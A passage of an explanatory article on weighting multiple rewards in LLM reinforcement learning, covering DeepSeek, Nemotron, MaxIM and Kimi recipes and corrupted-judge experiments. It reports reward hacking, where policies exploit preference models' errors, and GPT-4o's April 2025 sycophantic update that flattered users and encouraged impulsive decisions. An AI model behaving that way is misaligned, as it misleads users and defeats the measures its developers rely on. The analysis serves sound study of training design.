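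A program can compute that share, but like a preference score, it varies continuously. DeepSeek added it directly to the other rewards. If half the responses in a group are correct and the language share has a standard deviation of 0.02, correctness has 25 times as much influence. If all the responses are correct and well formatted, the language share determines the entire update. A reward with a tiny spread can therefore teach a habit without competing much with correctness on problems the model is still learning.

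In a test on a 7B model, language consistency declined steadily without the language consistency reward and held steady with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward because people find the output easier to read.

Preference rewards came in during the second and last stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gives the total as

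$$r=r_{\text{reasoning}}+r_{\text{general}}+r_{\text{language}}$$

where the general part is a preference score plus a format reward. The formula suggests a trade-off between correctness and helpfulness within each response, but DeepSeek applied the rule-based rewards to reasoning prompts and the preference models to general ones. It also assigned each general prompt to either helpfulness or safety, so those two scores never met in one response either.

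GRPO normalises each group separately, so the balance between correctness and helpfulness in this recipe depends mainly on how many prompts of each kind are in the batch and how many of their groups are active. The scale of the preference score matters only relative to the format and language rewards, which apply to the same responses.

DeepSeek also tried to make the scores harder to exploit. To train the helpfulness model, it had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of responses four times in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It balanced the lengths of winning and losing responses across the data so that the model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, while the safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scores the reasoning too.

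Even so, DeepSeek used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps "may lead to reward hacking". Its evidence is a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. This is consistent with reward hacking, but a model might also get worse at programming because it was training on something else. Human ratings of the model's answers to help requests, before and after the run, would have distinguished better between the two explanations.

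The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives another reason for the late start: preference rewards became feasible only after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. Of the two reasons, only the risk of hacking also supports stopping after 400 steps.

### Recipes from 2026 models

Several more recent models were also trained on preference scores and verifiable rewards in separate stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning first on many verifiable tasks at once, then on software engineering, and then on human preferences. NVIDIA mixed the verifiable tasks partly to stop the model from getting worse at one while learning another. A separate preference stage lacks that protection unless it includes some verifiable tasks. NVIDIA trained a later model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on chat and safety in the same stage as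 mathematics and code.

The developers of Mellum 2 avoided mixing learned and verifiable rewards by using a programmatic check for every training prompt and no reward model. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), noise from a reward model "could dominate the gradient signal".

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) puts preference scores on a fixed scale. A reward model compares each response with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the response is better. The training code lowers this confidence if the response is too long, then converts it into a win rate. Since a win rate can't exceed 1, a response with a win rate near 1 gains little from exploiting the reward model further. Because the length penalty is part of the preference score, there is also no separate length weight to balance against that score.

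NVIDIA kept length as a separate reward term when training Nemotron 3 Nano. The reward model scored only the final answer, but the hidden reasoning quickly grew longer during preference training. NVIDIA doesn't regard this as reward hacking, since the reward model didn't score the extra reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a correction that compares each response's length with the rest of its group, with separate coefficients for reasoning and answer. Only high-quality responses can receive the bonus for conciseness, so it is a conditional reward of the kind described in the previous section.

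Exact numbers are available for a few recipes. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes tool-use training in which the reward is the share of required criteria that a response meets, minus a term for forbidden content. If the model causes an unrequested side effect, its reward is between −0.25 and 0, however many criteria it meets. In another run, responses lose up to 0.25 for exceeding 32,768 tokens, but only if they score no better than their group's average. These runs subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so a penalty of 0.25 keeps its size relative to the other rewards.

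Another option is to use the learned scores early and remove them later. *MaxIM* (2026) trains a model to summarise long conversations, using a task reward between 0 and 1 and two model-based scores, for sufficiency and consistency. It first rescales each score r:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-b)/\sigma}}-\frac12$$

Here b is the score's midpoint and σ its typical standard deviation within a prompt, both measured once on the model before reinforcement learning. The result lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and a neutral summary gets zero, so the model can't gain reward just by prolonging a conversation. A summary one standard deviation above the midpoint gets 0.23, which the weights of 0.30 for sufficiency and 0.11 for consistency reduce to 0.07 and 0.03, before further scaling by the number of turns. Because σ is fixed, differences between nearly identical scores stay small, whereas per-reward normalisation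 would enlarge them. The weights stay constant until step 450, then fall smoothly to zero by step 600.

Moonshot AI used the same idea for Kimi K2.5, in which one model assigns work to several others. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the reward adds two terms to task performance, one for a real gain in speed and one for all the helpers finishing. The weights on both terms fall to zero during training so the model can't keep collecting reward by creating unnecessary helpers. Moonshot discloses the terms, but not enough about the optimiser, data and ablations for others to reproduce the method.

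Under summed-reward GRPO, such a fade-out would be more abrupt than the gradual change in weight suggests, because in groups where all responses tie on the other rewards, the extra reward keeps its full influence until its weight is almost zero.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT on many reward signals and says that the signals' relative weights, which it doesn't publish, shape the final behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

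In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) added that the update had introduced an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

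Adding a new reward can weaken the primary signal's influence even if the primary signal itself doesn't change. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the primary signal but 1.5 points higher on predicted user ratings. Once OpenAI adds the ratings, the flattering reply leads by 0.5 points. Normalisation can weaken the primary signal's influence further. In GRPO, adding a second, uncorrelated reward with the same effective weight lowers the correlation between the advantage and the first reward from 1 to 0.71.

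The posts show that OpenAI added the reward, that the released model was sycophantic and that OpenAI thinks the two are connected, but not how much the reward contributed. OpenAI calls its account an "early assessment" and lists other changes in the same update, including to memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial alone. It doesn't report a run that removed only the user-rating reward. Nor does it explain in the posts what the primary signal was, how it combined that signal with the user-rating reward, or how it turned past ratings into scores for new responses. The case is therefore good evidence that adding a plausible reward can be risky, but a developer can't use it to determine what weight would have been safe.

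OpenAI missed the problem in its checks for a related reason. Its tests with a small number of users gave positive results, but the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the tests shared a bias with the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It released the update because of the positive user results, and later called that decision wrong.

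### A corrupted criterion

Montero and colleagues tested what happens when one reward is deliberately unreliable. In their medical training, they corrupted the judge's marks for the criterion that was consistently weakest in normal runs. They compared the soft minimum, which gives extra weight to a response's lowest normalised scores, with the hard minimum, which counts only the lowest. The table shows the corrupted criterion's weight as a multiple of an equal share, averaged over five runs of a 3B model:

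| Marks for the chosen criterion | Soft minimum | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| A random 25% reversed | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| A random 50% reversed | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| A random 25% of passes changed to fails | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Reversing half of a criterion's marks at random makes them uninformative. The criterion still gets 1.19 times an equal share of the weight under the soft minimum and 2.10 times under the hard minimum. With ten criteria, that would be 12% and 21% of the total weight. GDPO would give it 10%, which is also too much.

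In the first row, where the marks are correct, neither method gave the weakest criterion appreciable extra weight. The extra weight in this test went more to noise than to real weakness because both methods compare a response with its group. A criterion that nearly every response fails doesn't stand out in that comparison, whereas a criterion marked by coin toss puts half the responses below the group average every time.

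If a developer knows that a criterion matters less, they can lower its weight after normalisation. With a weight of 0.2, the criterion's share fell to 0.83 of an equal share under the soft minimum and 0.30 under the hard minimum. Each change in its score also counts a fifth as much, so its total influence under the soft minimum is about 0.17 of an equal share.

The corruption had no detectable effect on the final models, whose HealthBench scores differed from those of clean runs by between −0.007 and +0.008. But the errors were independent for each response, so they largely averaged out. Montero and colleagues didn't test consistent errors, which are the ones a policy can exploit. For example, a judge that always overrates long or flattering answers pushes the model in the same direction in every batch.

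### Scores that rise together

Yuan and colleagues tested AMRP, their rule for shifting weight towards lagging rewards, on open-ended requests as well as maths. ArmoRM, a single reward model, scored each response for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. They trained on prompts from the HelpSteer2 collection, then used the same three scores to test the models on prompts from AlpacaEval, ArenaHard and MT-Bench:

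| Model | Untrained | Fixed equal weights | AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.91 | 78.92 | 79.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.75 | 81.01 | 81.55 |

AMRP adds 0.58 and 0.54 points here, compared with 23 points of accuracy on maths. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gains to the high correlation between the scores, and a simple calculation supports this explanation. If two rewards have equal spreads, equal weights and a correlation of 0.9, doubling one weight produces new totals that have a correlation of 0.997 with the old ones. The ranking of the responses hardly changes, so the update hardly changes either. If the rewards instead have a correlation of −0.8, the correlation between the old and new totals falls to 0.71. Careful weighting therefore matters most when the rewards disagree.

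The three scores can agree closely and still be wrong, because they all come from one model, ArmoRM, and may share its mistakes. A response that exploits ArmoRM could raise all three at once, and no reweighting would correct that. ArmoRM also scored the test, so the 21-point rise for Qwen under fixed weights doesn't measure how much people would prefer the trained model's answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP "does not validate the rewards themselves".

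### When a reward lags because it is wrong

Most of the adaptive rules give more weight to a reward that is rare or has a low average. This is useful when the reward is a valid measure of a hard skill. For example, when a correctness reward that 2% of responses earn is combined with a preference score, the density rule multiplies the correctness advantages by 3.6 in groups of four, which offsets the preference score's greater energy. Because the answer check is exact, the extra weight strengthens an accurate signal.

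A preference reward can also lag because the judge is harsh. Suppose 90% of responses are correct, and a judge gives them an average of 4 out of 10 for style because it rarely gives any response more than 5. SA-MRPO, which weights rewards by their distance from the maximum, gives style six times the weight of correctness. AMRP's shortfall factor, with the settings from the maths runs, also favours style about six to one. Normalisation removes the judge's harshness from the advantages, but both rules calculate the weights from the raw averages, so a harsh judge still increases the weight on style.

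The mistake does more harm if the judge scores style incorrectly. The policy then has a strong incentive to exploit the judge's errors, and the resulting rise in the lagging score looks like progress. If the policy can't raise the score, the extra weight remains.

A developer can't tell a hard skill from a bad judge by the reward statistics alone, since both produce a low average that improves slowly. The developer also needs other evidence, such as people's readings of the low-scoring responses or a test that the judge doesn't score. DeepSeek noticed its problem on programming contests, which its helpfulness model didn't score. OpenAI's user tests came out positive, but they relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new reward.
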